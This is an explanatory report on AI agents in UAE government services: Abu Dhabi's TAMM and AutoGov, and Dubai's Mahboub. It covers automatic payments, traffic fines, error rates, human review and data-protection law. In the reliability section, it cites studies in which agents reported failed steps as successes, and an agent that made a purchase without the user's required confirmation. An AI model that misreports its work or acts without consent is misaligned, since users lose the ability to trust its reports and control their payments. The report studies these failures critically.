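The TAMM AI Assistant, a chatbot separate from AutoGov, handles most questions and can also complete many services, though press reports often treat everything TAMM does as one function. Khalfan Al Jasmi, who manages the product, says in *Abu Dhabi puts people at the heart of AI-driven government services* (Ghaith, 2025) that every step takes place inside the chat. The user starts that chat, so they know about the transaction.

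Before AutoGov, when TAMM had about 700 services, it already alerted people to overdue payments and to Emirates IDs or driving licences that were about to expire, according to the Department of Government Enablement.

AutoGov also prepares renewals and handles payment. Wesam Lootah, who heads digital government at the Department of Government Enablement (DGE), told Yovchev (2026) in *TAMM & AI in Government* that AutoGov detects when a licence is due for renewal, checks whether the user is eligible and coordinates the government entities involved. Software may also approve some renewals. Two weeks before the launch, DGE (2025) listed "predictive decision processing for routine approvals" among the new version's features but did not name the approvals.

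The table separates what officials and published guides have described from what remains unconfirmed. One of these guides, *All About TAMM Drive and Transport Service Abu Dhabi* from the classifieds website dubizzle, reports that AutoGov can renew a driving licence or car registration with prior consent.

| Task | Reminding | Preparing | Paying or completing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Yes | Yes, including an eligibility check | AutoGov, with consent |
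| Car registration | Yes | Probably the same checks | AutoGov, with consent |
| Utility bills | Yes, if overdue | Little to prepare | AutoGov |
| Routine health appointments | Probably, on the user's dashboard | Presumably finds a time | AutoGov books; no description of paying for the visit |
| Emirates ID | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed for AutoGov |
| Traffic and parking fines | Yes, if the overdue alerts include fines | Little to prepare | The user can pay in TAMM; unconfirmed for AutoGov |

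AutoGov's published tasks do not include residence visas. The emirate could not automate those by itself because the ICP handles them. It is unclear whether "licence renewals" includes trade licences, so a shop owner should check the app before relying on automatic renewal.

### Switching it on and setting limits

Ruba Al Hassan, a senior official at the department, used her car registration to explain standing permission. "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it," she said, adding that AutoGov is optional (Rashid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*).

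Users can set preferences and "automation levels" for different recurring services, according to Lacsina's *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025*. Depending on what the levels are, a resident might let AutoGov pay the electricity bill but ask only for a reminder about the car. The public descriptions do not list the levels.

Those descriptions also leave out most of what someone would want to know before handing over a bank card:

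- whether the user can set a maximum amount for a payment;
- how many days' notice AutoGov gives before it pays;
- where to withdraw permission, and whether that stops a payment already under way;
- who returns the money if AutoGov pays the wrong bill or pays twice.

The app may well show some of this during set-up. A resident who can't find it there could ask the government's call centre on 800 555 before agreeing.

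How AutoGov takes payment is also unclear. TAMM's App Store page lists bank cards, Apple Pay, Google Pay, Samsung Pay and the app's own TAMM Wallet as payment methods. AutoGov seems most likely to use a saved card or the wallet when the user isn't there to confirm. The wallet would be safer if AutoGov accepts it, because a mistaken payment could not exceed the balance unless the wallet refills automatically.

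#### Dubai's older version

Residents can give standing permission for automatic renewals without any AI being involved. Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) let drivers sign up for automatic renewal of their car registration years before AutoGov, as Gulf News' *Now, have your vehicle registered automatically* reported. The service was free, drivers used the authority's e-wallet, and one aim was to help them avoid late fines.

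Dubai's RTA also published a manual, *Auto Renewal Subscription* (2018), which takes the driver through the screens and lists what prevents a subscription: an uninspected car, no insurance, no e-wallet or an expired registration. The Department of Government Enablement does not appear to have published anything comparable for AutoGov.

Judging by the list, some owners may still have to think about their car registration, which Al Hassan hopes never to do again. In Dubai, cars less than three years old don't need an annual test. If Abu Dhabi's conditions are similar, the owner of a new, insured car could forget about the registration, but the owner of a ten-year-old car would still have to get it inspected. Somebody also has to choose the insurance, and its price can change every year.

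### Whether AutoGov pays parking tickets

In July 2026, Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* reported that AutoGov "pays what's owed without being asked". The article drew on two long interviews with Mohamed Al Askar, TAMM's director general. Its opening also included parking tickets among the things AI takes care of in Abu Dhabi.

Stanciuc (2026) then combined the two points in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*, writing that TAMM pays your parking fine "sometimes before you ask". Stanciuc credited Axios for the account of AutoGov, so the article does not independently confirm it.

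The claim about payment is accurate only if it means that AutoGov does not ask each time. Al Hassan says users must consent first. No official source suggests that AutoGov takes money from people who have never switched it on.

The claim about parking tickets is weaker. Axios credited AI in general with handling them, and only the later article suggested that the app does this unprompted. The department describes AutoGov as handling recurring tasks, and most drivers don't get parking fines regularly. TAMM lists traffic fines, parking and tolls among the bills that users can pay in the app, so a driver can settle a ticket there but should not assume that AutoGov has already done so.

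### What TAMM's figures count

In January 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) reported that TAMM had 3.8 million users and more than 1,150 services, and resolved 95% of requests through AI. These figures often appear next to descriptions of AutoGov, but none measures AutoGov's use. The last row of the table comes from Lootah's October interview with Yovchev.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it is not AutoGov's total |
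|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million users | People who use TAMM for anything | They may never have switched AutoGov on |
| More than 1,150 services | Services on offer, however rarely people use them | AutoGov handles only some recurring ones |
| 95% of requests resolved through AI | A share of requests, with neither "request" nor "resolved" defined | It includes requests that users made themselves |
| 1.9 million cases completed through conversational AI | Services finished in a chat | The AI Assistant handles the chats |
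| 17 million transactions a year, 96% "completed autonomously" | Transactions across the whole app | It gives no separate number for AutoGov |

TAMM had 4.5 million users by October 2026, compared with an emirate population that the department had put at just over 4.1 million in January, after a year of 7.5% growth. Visitors and investors can also use TAMM, so the total probably includes many people who live elsewhere. A count of residents who had used the app in the past month would be more informative.

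The 95% figure must cover much more than conversations with a chatbot. Even if all 1.9 million chat cases fell within a single year, they would be about 11% of 17 million transactions. Most of the rest presumably went through ordinary on-screen forms, with software checking the application afterwards. A resident who filled in a form and got instant approval could therefore count as someone whose request AI resolved.

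AutoGov was less than three months old when the department published the 95% figure. Nine months later, Lootah said 96% of transactions were completed autonomously. If the two percentages measure the same thing, which is uncertain, AutoGov had made little difference to the total. That would be unsurprising, because AutoGov mostly takes over transactions that were already digital and changes who starts them.

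Other numbers are larger but no more helpful. Counterpoint Research, a technology research firm that interviewed Al Askar, reported more than 100 million interactions a month, with 70% completed instantly. That is about 70 interactions for every transaction, so the count must include small actions such as opening a page. Al Askar has also said TAMM eliminates more than 36 million visits to service centres a year, or about two per transaction. The department did not explain how it made this estimate, though some paper procedures did need two trips, one to apply and one to collect the result.

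All the figures for users, services and transactions come from the Abu Dhabi government, which does not name an outside auditor. The government also has a growing interest in TAMM's reputation because in October 2026 it set up a venture to offer the platform to other governments, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026). The figures may still be accurate, but a foreign government considering the system would surely ask for AutoGov's own results.

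The department does not appear to have published basic results, such as how many people have given standing permission, how many renewals and payments AutoGov has made, and what share of them it had to reverse. TAMM's App Store description promotes the AI Assistant but does not mention AutoGov.

### Complaints from users

The complaints on the App Store page are about TAMM as a whole, and none mentions AutoGov. Two reviewers had trouble finding the services they wanted, and one of them also found the app slow. A third reported raising a complaint and being told by email that staff had been in touch. The reviewer replied that nobody had, and the complaint closed automatically for lack of a response.

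That experience conflicts with what Al Askar told Axios. He said that when someone sends in a photo of a broken streetlight, the responsible entity cannot close the request until that person confirms the repair. But the rule may apply only to such reports, and the app may have improved since the review, which is undated.

A few reviews can't outweigh the department's reported 92.5% satisfaction rate, but they concern complaint handling, the part of the service that matters most after a wrong payment. Someone who pays by hand can stop when an amount looks odd. Someone who relies on AutoGov may notice only afterwards, and then needs a complaints system that keeps the case open until a person has looked at it.

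### Fewer missed deadlines, less checking

Missing some renewal deadlines costs little. According to the UAE Government's *Renewal of driving licence*, residents renew every five years, and drivers who are more than a month late pay AED 10 a month. A resident who forgot for half a year would owe about AED 60. Avoiding that charge is a small benefit, but keeping the licence valid also matters.

Utility bills arrive far more often, so automatic payment saves more effort, but the amounts vary. Suppose a teacher in Abu Dhabi normally pays AED 400 a month for water and electricity, and a leak raises one bill to AED 1,400. If she pays by hand, she will probably notice and call a plumber. If AutoGov pays, she may not notice until the next bill is just as high. The extra AED 1,000 in the first month is more than eight years of late charges on a driving licence.

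A spending limit would solve most of this problem. She could let AutoGov pay bills up to AED 500 and require her approval for larger ones. Without a limit, bank alerts for every card payment would be a reasonable substitute, though they would reach her after the money had gone.

Licence fees are better suited to standing permission because the price is fixed and the driver nearly always wants the renewal. The main exceptions are drivers who have sold their car or are about to leave the country. Permission that lasts until the user withdraws it could remain in place after the reason for giving it has gone, so asking the user to confirm it each year would be worth the small interruption.

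Fines are the least suitable for automatic payment, because a driver may want to contest one, and paying automatically would skip that decision. Drivers must settle all their traffic fines before they renew a licence, so a driver who tells AutoGov to renew might expect it either to stop and ask about an unpaid fine or to pay the fine first. Officials have not explained which it does. Until they do, renewing by hand is safer for anyone who disputes a fine.

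When AutoGov books a check-up, a mistake puts little money at risk, but choosing a suitable appointment may involve medical information. Licensed health facilities in Abu Dhabi must normally join Malaffi, an exchange that held 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025. Rashid reports that the rules let facilities share records through Malaffi without written consent, and that it is unclear what permission AI needs to use them afterwards. The set-up screen should let residents agree to automatic bookings without also agreeing to an AI analysis of their medical history.

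### How the government answers the concern

When Rashid asked about trust, Al Hassan pointed to the government's record of finishing projects and handling emergencies such as the pandemic. The same article cites a 2026 survey by the communications firm Edelman, in which 86% of people in the UAE said they trusted the government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries.

That trust probably makes people more willing to switch AutoGov on. But a faulty meter or an outdated record can still cause a wrong bill, however good the government's intentions are. AutoGov's error rate and a promise to refund mistaken payments within a fixed time would be better evidence than trust.

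Lootah gave Yovchev a more practical answer, saying that each use of AI involves explicit decisions about where it supports a professional and where a human keeps full authority. His examples were doctors and the teams that monitor roads. When AutoGov pays a bill in the background, the person with authority is presumably the user, who exercised it when they consented and may not check again for years.

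The Department of Government Enablement says it monitors threats around the clock and builds TAMM to strict security standards. This should help keep thieves out of people's accounts, but it would not catch a genuine bill for the wrong amount.

Users may soon find it easier to report such a bill. Rasheed's *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026* reported in November that TAMM would get a digital contact centre, where people explain what they need in Arabic or English and the system directs them to the right government entity. The government also planned to show the newest version of TAMM at GITEX, a technology fair, from 7 to 11 December. The contact centre could save the teacher with the AED 1,400 bill a search for the right office, but she would still need someone there with the power to refund her.

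## Driving licences and traffic fines

Drivers in Dubai can pay a traffic fine through Mahboub, the AI assistant of the city's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA). The RTA is upgrading Mahboub to pay the fine and then renew the car's registration in the same conversation. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a state news agency overview published by Emirates 24|7, groups Mahboub with AutoGov and Ajman's licence renewals.

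Varghese forecast in April that residents could pay a fine with a single request, and Dubai is close to offering that. He did not forecast that AI would issue fines or rule on objections, and Dubai's announced plans do not appear to have an AI agent do either.

In Dubai, a driving licence allows a resident to drive, and a car registration allows the car on the road. The two have separate requirements, and so far Mahboub's upgrade mainly concerns the car.

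### How to renew a driving licence in Dubai

The nurse's five-yearly renewal has four steps:

1. She takes an eye test at an approved optical centre.
2. She settles her traffic fines.
3. She applies and pays the fee.
4. The RTA issues the new licence, and she prints it or has it delivered.

When the RTA explained the licence renewal process in 2022, the only visit it mentioned was for the eye test, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA offers renewal of driving licenses at Dubai International Airport*. The other steps have since become simpler. In 2025 the RTA merged 33 driver licensing services into 15, put them all on its website and switched on automatic notifications, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Streamlines Driver Licensing Services by 53% from 33 to 15*.

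| Step | What an AI agent could do | What the nurse must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the licence is expiring | Alert her and prepare the form | Nothing |
| Eye test | Book it and attach the result | Take the test |
| Traffic fines | List them, and pay with permission | Decide whether to pay or object |
| Fee | Pay with permission | Approve the amount |
| Issue of the licence | Approve it once she has met the conditions | Nothing |
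| Delivery | Arrange it | Confirm her address |

An agent could handle most of this renewal because the conditions are a test result, a payment and no unpaid fines, which software can check without judging the nurse's case. The fine is the difficult step, because settling it means either paying it or persuading someone to cancel it.

It is hard to say how much time this would save across Dubai. The RTA issued 119,188 driving licences in the first half of 2026, according to its *Press Releases*, but that total covers only 96,400 new licences and 22,788 exchanged for foreign ones, not renewals.

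#### An eye test on a phone

The RTA has built eyesight and colour-blindness tests that drivers can take in an app instead of visiting an optician. Drivers answer with hand gestures, and software scores the result (Al Bayan, *طرق دبي" تشارك في "جيتكس" بـ 13 مبادرة لتطوير التنقل بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). At the GITEX technology fair in December, the authority is also showing a "smart medical cabin" that combines medical checks, an eye test and a check of the other requirements for renewing a licence.

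Al Bayan gives no date when drivers can start using either one to renew, so the nurse should still plan to visit an optical centre.

The app would save her more time than the cabin, but its results are harder to trust because it has to check who is taking the test, how far they are from the screen and whether anyone is helping. If it failed her by mistake, she would have to visit an optician, but a mistaken pass could leave someone with poor eyesight driving for five years. It would make sense to send anyone with a borderline result to an optician.

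The RTA also uses AI to examine learners. In *Dubai driving tests get smarter with AI-powered system*, Ahmed describes a system that tracks the car to within two centimetres and can replay the learner's errors. Emirates 24|7 reports that the rules for driving tests change on 1 January 2027, when six mistakes could mean an instant fail. Neither development affects the nurse, who already has a licence.

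### What Mahboub can do

The RTA launched Mahboub as a chatbot in October 2018, before most of the systems now described as agentic existed, and added generative AI in 2024. By August 2025, customers could use it to pay fines and renew a vehicle's registration, according to RTA's *Revamping Services and Initiatives Through the Virtual Assistant (mahboub)* (2025).

The October 2026 upgrade lets Mahboub combine such tasks. According to Emarat Al Youm, it activates specialised AI assistants that coordinate the steps a request needs, such as paying a vehicle's fines and then renewing its registration. Unpaid fines would otherwise interrupt the renewal. Both Emarat Al Youm and Emirates 24|7's *RTA upgrades Mahboub with Agentic AI* (2026) report that customers prove their identity with UAE Pass and pay through Dubai's government payment platform, all within one chat.

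The first services include:

- renewing a vehicle's registration;
- paying the vehicle's fines;
- issuing a clearance certificate for the vehicle;
- renewing the reservation of a number plate.

Driving licence renewal is not among the services named, so the nurse may be able to renew her car's registration through Mahboub but still have to renew her driving licence on the RTA's website.

#### Whether the upgrade is open to the public

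Reports differ on whether the new version was available to the public. On 22 October, Emarat Al Youm wrote that the RTA had developed it ahead of its public release. Ten days later, Saseendran reported in *Dubai motorists to face less traffic and get faster RTA services* that the upgraded platform "already" let customers complete five vehicle licensing services through the RTA's app, its website and WhatsApp. In December, the RTA presented the agentic version at GITEX.

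Most likely, drivers can already complete single transactions, as they could in 2025, while the RTA is still introducing the linked version. A driver can check by asking Mahboub to renew a registration that has a fine attached. If it handles both in one conversation, the linked version is available.

#### How fast it is and how many people use it

Saseendran reports that vehicle transactions take less than five minutes and that the RTA aims to double the speed of service. The change for drivers is modest, because the RTA was already promising transactions "within minutes" in August 2025. The upgrade's main benefit is probably that drivers no longer have to work out which task comes first.

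The five-minute figure also excludes the car's inspection, if it needs one. Al Bayan reports that the RTA's mobile units, which cover more than 98% of Dubai, inspect a car in 20 to 25 minutes and enter the result directly in the authority's system. An owner who books one can avoid a trip to a test centre, but an inspector still has to examine the car.

The number of services Mahboub offers depends on what the RTA counts. In August 2025 the RTA counted 330. Dubai Media Office's *AED 5.3 billion in Revenue Generated Through RTA’s Digital Channels in 2025*, which reports the RTA's results for that year, lists 32 interactive services. Saseendran's report lists five licensing services and about 100 that provide information. The larger totals presumably include many questions that Mahboub can answer, so the five licensing services are the best guide to what it can complete for a car owner.

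Most people have used it to ask questions. By August 2025 it had handled more than 27 million conversations and completed 800,000 transactions, or one for every 34. The RTA's self-service kiosks completed more than a million transactions in 2025 alone.

The RTA nevertheless wants to deliver 10% of its services through Mahboub by the end of 2026 and 50% by the end of 2027, which is ambitious. If the target counts the services available in the chat, the RTA could meet it even if most drivers kept using the website.

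#### Expired registrations

Registration renewals are a good place to start, because many drivers miss them. Dubai Police had issued nearly 50,000 fines for expired registration in 2026 by the start of November (The National, *Dubai Police issue nearly 50,000 fines to drivers with expired registration*, 2026), or roughly 160 a day.

A reminder and a five-minute renewal would help owners who forgot, but would do less for those whose cars cannot pass inspection or who cannot afford to pay old fines. A senior traffic officer told the newspaper that unregistered vehicles are dangerous because they have not had safety checks, so an agent should never renew a registration just to save the owner from a fine.

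### The five stages of a traffic fine

Gulf News' forecast covered only the fourth of a fine's five stages. The table shows how far Dubai's announced uses of AI cover the other four.

| Stage | What happens | Announced use of AI in Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the offence | A camera, sensor or officer records it | The RTA analyses driving behaviour and sends alerts |
| Issuing the fine | The police or another authority decides that the driver owes money | No role for an AI agent |
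| Notifying the driver | The fine appears on the driver's or vehicle's record | Mahboub can deal with a vehicle's fines |
| Paying | The driver settles the fine | Mahboub takes the payment |
| Objecting | The driver asks the authority to cancel or correct the fine | No role for an AI agent |

#### Detecting and issuing

AI is already used to detect bad driving. Al Bayan describes an RTA system called smart monitoring, which uses AI to analyse driving data from tracking devices and sensors. The system is meant to make transport safer and inspections more efficient, so it probably covers commercial vehicles rather than the nurse's car. The RTA has also launched a system that monitors whether delivery motorcycles follow the rules.

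Software may issue an alert when a rider brakes sharply, but a fine requires someone to decide that the rider broke a particular rule and has no good excuse. If the RTA began turning alerts into fines automatically, drivers would need to know, because a sensor fault could produce hundreds of wrong fines before anyone noticed.

The RTA's updated AI strategy covers 41 areas of its work. Saseendran's account of it includes traffic management, licensing, buses and complaints, but does not mention AI agents that issue fines. Dubai Police, which fines drivers for offences such as driving an unregistered car, is a separate body and could have its own plans.

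#### Notifying and paying

In August, Juma Salem bin Suwaidan, head of Dubai Police's traffic department, urged drivers to check their traffic records and pay what they owed to avoid legal action, Al Bayan reported. His appeal suggests some drivers don't know about their fines or ignore them.

An agent could help the first group by telling them about a fine on the day it appears, with the time, place and photograph. The nurse would then still remember where she had parked. If she learns about the fine only when she renews her registration months later, she may have lost the receipt that would prove her right.

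The RTA stopped accepting fine payments at its service centres in June 2021 and moved them to digital channels, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA shifts part of vehicle licensing services to smart platforms*. Mahboub therefore replaces an online payment that was already short, which limits how much time a single request can save.

#### Objecting

In 2025, the RTA added a service to its website for contesting violations. Dubai Media Office's account doesn't specify which violations the service covers. It may cover only those the RTA handles itself, so it makes sense for a driver with a speeding fine from Dubai Police to check with the police first.

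The strategy aims to cut the time for processing cases and complaints by 20% to 30%, which is its closest link to drivers' objections. If objections count as cases, drivers might get an answer sooner, with a 60-day wait falling to between 42 and 48 days. The target concerns speed, and Saseendran does not report any plan for software to decide the outcome.

An agent could still do a lot before anyone decides. On 1 November 2026, the RTA and Dubai Police changed the speed limits on five streets, raising three and lowering two. If a driver received a speeding fine on one of them that week, an agent could check which limit was in force at the time of the offence. It could also find a parking payment that the driver had made with one wrong digit in the plate number.

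Other objections depend on facts that aren't in any database. A driver may have stopped illegally because a passenger was ill, or because the sign showing the restriction had fallen down. An officer has to decide whether to believe the driver and whether the reason is good enough. Software could sensibly cancel fines that the records show to be wrong and leave the rest to a person, but it should never reject an objection merely because the records don't support it.

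### Paying at once or objecting first

Dubai's parking fines range from AED 100 to AED 10,000, according to Emirates 24|7. Suppose the nurse's fine is AED 100, about $27, and she has a receipt showing she paid for parking.

Paying the fine at once costs her AED 100 and stops it from blocking her renewals. If she objects first, she either wins and pays nothing, or loses and still owes the AED 100 after spending some time on the objection. With a receipt, she is clearly better off objecting.

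Some emirates reduce traffic fines for drivers who pay promptly, and such a discount would make the decision closer. Suppose, for illustration, that she could get 25% off but would lose the discount by objecting. Paying now would cost AED 75. Objecting would cost, on average, AED 100 multiplied by her chance of losing, so it would be cheaper only if her chance of winning were above 25%. The break-even chance equals the percentage discount, whatever the size of the fine.

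| Her chance of winning | Average cost of objecting to an AED 100 fine | Cost of paying with a 25% discount | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | AED 90 | AED 75 | Pay |
| 25% | AED 75 | AED 75 | Equal |
| 50% | AED 50 | AED 75 | Object |
| 90% | AED 10 | AED 75 | Object |

This calculation leaves out her time, which may be worth more than AED 100. For a fine of AED 10,000, the same discount would be worth AED 2,500, and it would be well worth spending an afternoon gathering evidence before choosing.

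It also leaves out black points. Drivers receive these penalty points for more serious offences and can lose their licence because of them. A discount reduces the fine but not the points, so a driver who needs their licence for work may want to contest an offence that carries points even when the chance of winning is fairly low.

#### Whether paying ends the right to object

The RTA's announcement of its online service does not state whether drivers can contest a violation after paying it. An authority could reasonably treat payment as acceptance of the fine. The nurse should therefore object before she pays, or first get written confirmation that she can claim the money back after paying.

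Her driving licence expires next month, and she has to settle her fines before she can renew it. If the authority takes two months to decide on her objection, she will have to pay a fine she disputes or let the licence lapse. The late charge is small, but she needs a valid licence to drive to work, so she may have little choice but to pay.

Mahboub's new ability to link tasks could make this problem worse. When a driver asks to renew a registration, the quickest way for the assistant to do it is to pay every fine first. The nurse might approve a single total without noticing that it includes the fine she meant to contest. The published accounts do not describe a way to contest a fine within the chat.

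The RTA could solve this by having Mahboub list each fine separately and ask whether the driver wants to pay or contest it. Better still, it could let drivers renew while an objection is pending, since it could still collect the money if they lost. Until the RTA offers something similar, the nurse should open her record of fines and deal with the disputed one before asking Mahboub to renew anything.

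Objecting early helps most. If the nurse had objected to the fine on the day she received it, the authority would have had more time to answer before her licence expired.

### Dubai's other AI programmes

The RTA plans to use agentic AI in half of its operations and services by the end of 2027, four months before the federal deadline. Its director general, Mattar Al Tayer, told Al Bayan that the authority would expand the systems that prove useful, under approved rules and the supervision of specialist teams. The RTA has planned 40 AI products for the first two stages and finished 11 of them.

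The schedule is slightly unclear. Saseendran reports that the strategy lasts two and a half years, so it would end in 2029 if it began in November. That length fits Al Tayer's date only if the RTA counts from the middle of 2025.

#### An AI auditor for licensing documents

The RTA's Agentic AI Auditor could affect driving licences without drivers seeing it. It checks licensing documents for anomalies and recommends corrections. Staff used to audit a sample, but the system is meant to check every document in the seven priority services it covers. The RTA expects it to work up to 21 times faster and save more than 25,000 hours a year.

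Fraud gives the authority a good reason to check more documents. Emirates 24|7 reports that Dubai Police uncovered a scheme that used fake licences to exploit agreements for exchanging foreign ones. Checking every document could catch more forgeries, but it would also flag more honest applicants whose documents look unusual. If the auditor wrongly flagged 1% of the 22,788 licences exchanged in the first half of 2026, about 228 people would have to explain themselves. Saseendran's report does not list the seven services, so this example assumes that licence exchange is one of them.

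According to that report, the auditor recommends corrective action, which suggests that an employee decides what to do about a suspicious document.

#### The accelerator for 33 government entities

The Dubai Future Foundation's October accelerator is at an earlier stage. The National emphasises services that the public uses, so the accelerator could plausibly cover licences and fines.

However, some of the uses it assesses will presumably prove impractical or not worth the cost, so an assessment does not mean that drivers will soon be able to use a service.

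#### The City AI Agent and the 93 agents

On 18 November Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Dubai's Crown Prince, approved the City AI Agent initiative. Saseendran reports that its agents are meant to identify what people need, carry out tasks and coordinate procedures across Dubai's government entities. This could eventually help the nurse more than Mahboub does, because her licence and speeding fines may involve both the RTA and the police. Saseendran gives no launch date and does not mention licences or fines.

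At the same event, Sheikh Hamdan launched 93 other agents, which are easily confused with the City AI Agent. They handle human resources, finance and procurement within the government's shared administrative system, and none of this work includes driving licences or fines.

The government expects the 93 agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year across 85 entities, save over 812,000 working hours and cut costs by more than AED 151 million. These are projections, since the agents had only just launched. The projected saving is about 86 seconds per task, which is believable for small jobs such as matching an invoice to an order. In total, it equals the work of roughly 390 full-time employees, or between four and five per entity.

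The projected saving is about AED 186 per hour saved. That seems high for routine office work, so the total may also include cheaper purchases or fewer errors. Drivers would benefit only indirectly, for instance if an entity moved some employees no longer needed for paperwork to answering objections.

| Programme | Position in early December 2026 | Does it deal with licences or fines? | Are the benefits measured or projected? |
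|---|---|---|---|
| Mahboub | Five vehicle services reported open; linked version on show at GITEX | Yes, vehicle registration and paying vehicle fines | The RTA reports transactions under five minutes; the doubled speed is a target |
| Agentic AI Auditor | Part of the RTA's updated strategy | Yes, it checks licensing documents | Projected |
| Accelerator | Assessing possible uses | Possibly | Too early to measure |
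| City AI Agent | Approved, with no launch date reported | Possibly, once it connects the relevant entities | Too early to measure |
| 93 administrative agents | Launched on 18 November | No | Projected |

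## Errors, human review and appeals

An AI agent can go wrong by using an out-of-date record, filing the wrong request, paying a charge the resident does not owe or refusing an application it should have approved. The table gives a hypothetical example of each.

| Mistake | Example | Who would probably notice | How to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The accountant's visa renewal names her former employer | The accountant, if she sees the form | Correct the original record, or the error will come back |
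| Wrong request | An agent cancels a child's visa instead of renewing it | The parents, perhaps only at a clinic or an airport | Restore the visa and waive any fines that followed |
| Charge not owed | An agent pays the teacher's water bill after a faulty meter reading | The teacher, when she checks her bank account | Refund the money |
| Wrong refusal | Software treats two spellings of a name as two people | The applicant, at once | Have someone with the power to overrule the software decide again |

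Applicants can easily notice a refusal, but it is hard to fix because they need an official to change the decision. A wrong record may cause no trouble for years, since a renewal can still go through.

The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, lists possible risks from the federal plan but reports no actual harm. It dates from April, before the government had launched any of the plan's agents.

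### How many errors there could be

Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions in 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office. If agents handled half of them and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 154,000 errors a year, or roughly 420 a day. If they got one in a hundred wrong, they would make about 1.54 million a year.

These figures are illustrative, because the government has not published an error rate for its agents or for the employees and systems that do the work now. If the present error rate were one in 200, the same transactions would already produce 770,000 errors a year, and agents that got one in 1,000 wrong would be a large improvement.

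Even so, 154,000 people would need a human to review their case. At an hour each, that would take about 75 full-time employees, which a federal workforce of 80,000 could spare. The real number would be higher, because people also ask for reviews of correct decisions, but the staff time required is not a good reason to refuse human review.

The federal government reports 92% customer satisfaction with its priority services, but satisfaction is a poor measure of how often those services make errors. Someone whose renewal takes two minutes may be happy with it and not notice that the form lists the wrong employer.

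#### How errors build up over several steps

An agent usually has to get several steps right, so small error rates add up. Suppose a renewal has six steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a mistake in one step does not affect the others. All six steps would succeed about 94% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself six times), so roughly six renewals in every hundred would go wrong. To get only one renewal in a thousand wrong, the agent could fail at each step no more than about once in 6,000 attempts.

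This is also an illustration, and real steps depend on one another. A wrong passport number at the start can make every later step wrong, and a later check can catch an earlier mistake.

If the resident reviewed the form before submission and caught nine mistakes out of ten, failures would fall from about six in a hundred to six in a thousand. The design guide's consent rule gives residents a chance to check the form, but this helps only if they read it before approving it.

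### How reliable AI agents are in tests

The best recent evidence comes from tests that give an agent the same task many times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The tasks came from retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy.

In each attempt, the agent talked to a simulated customer, looked up records, followed a written policy and made changes in a database. It passed only if the final records were correct and it had not changed anything it should have left alone. An agent renewing a licence does similar work.

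| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks completed correctly all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% in all 20. A government that tested it only once per service could easily overestimate its reliability. Ajman's first licence renewal calls for the same caution, because it showed only that an agent could do the job once.

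The result for Claude Opus 5 is more encouraging than it looks, because its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed nearly half of the tasks 20 times in a row. If its failures had fallen at random across the tasks, the chance of doing this on any given task would have been about 0.03% (0.665 to the power of 20). An authority could therefore test each service many times and let an agent handle only those it gets right consistently.

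#### Failures that people notice and failures they don't

Most of Claude Opus 5's failures involved trouble with its tools, such as failing to find a record or to recover from an error message. In 2% of its failed attempts, the main problem was a completed change that left the records wrong, compared with an average of 10.3% across the models. Such errors occurred in about 0.7% of all its attempts.

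A wrong change is worse than a stalled renewal, because the resident can usually see that a renewal has stalled, while the agent may report a wrong change as a success. The 0.7% figure probably underestimates these hidden errors, since Li and colleagues also found agents that carried on as if a failed step had worked.

These percentages do not predict mira's results, because the test used artificial records and customers, some of its policies ran to more than 3,000 words, and a simple visa renewal has fewer possible outcomes than an insurance claim. Newer models will probably do better, and an authority can use fixed rules for the decision itself. But 66.5% is far below 99.9%, so an authority that wants at most one error in a thousand has to prove that it meets that rate for each service.

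#### Whether better models solve the problem

AI models became much more capable over about two years of releases but only slightly more reliable, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on two sets of tasks.

Besides the success rate, the researchers, all at Princeton University, measured whether an agent does the same thing each time, copes with faults and rewording, can predict when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. Predicting failure matters most for human review, because mira has to identify a difficult case before it can pass it to an employee.

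Rabanser and colleagues also cite failures outside the laboratory. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the user's required confirmation. The purchase most closely resembles an agent paying a traffic fine before the driver has agreed.

Some mistakes start with an unclear request. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that the reliability of agents that operate ordinary computer programs depends partly on how people specify the task. It recommends letting agents ask questions to clear up ambiguity. For example, a parent who tells an assistant to "sort out my son's visa" before he leaves for university abroad might want to renew it or cancel it, and the assistant could ask which.

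### What the data protection law covers

The UAE's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), or Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, addresses automated decisions but does not protect residents in their dealings with the government. It came into force in January 2022. Article 18 gives people the right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, particularly those that have legal effects or harm them. It also requires the organisation to include a human in the review of such a decision if the person asks.

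That would help an applicant whose visa was wrongly refused, but Article 2 excludes government data and government entities that control or process personal data. It separately excludes personal data held by the security and judicial authorities. A decision by the ICP, GDRFA Dubai or a ministry therefore almost certainly falls outside the law.

| Who holds the data | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
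| A ministry, the ICP or another government body | No |
| The police, another security authority or a court | No |
| A private employer outside the free zones | Yes |
| A company in a free zone with its own data protection law | No, the zone's law applies |
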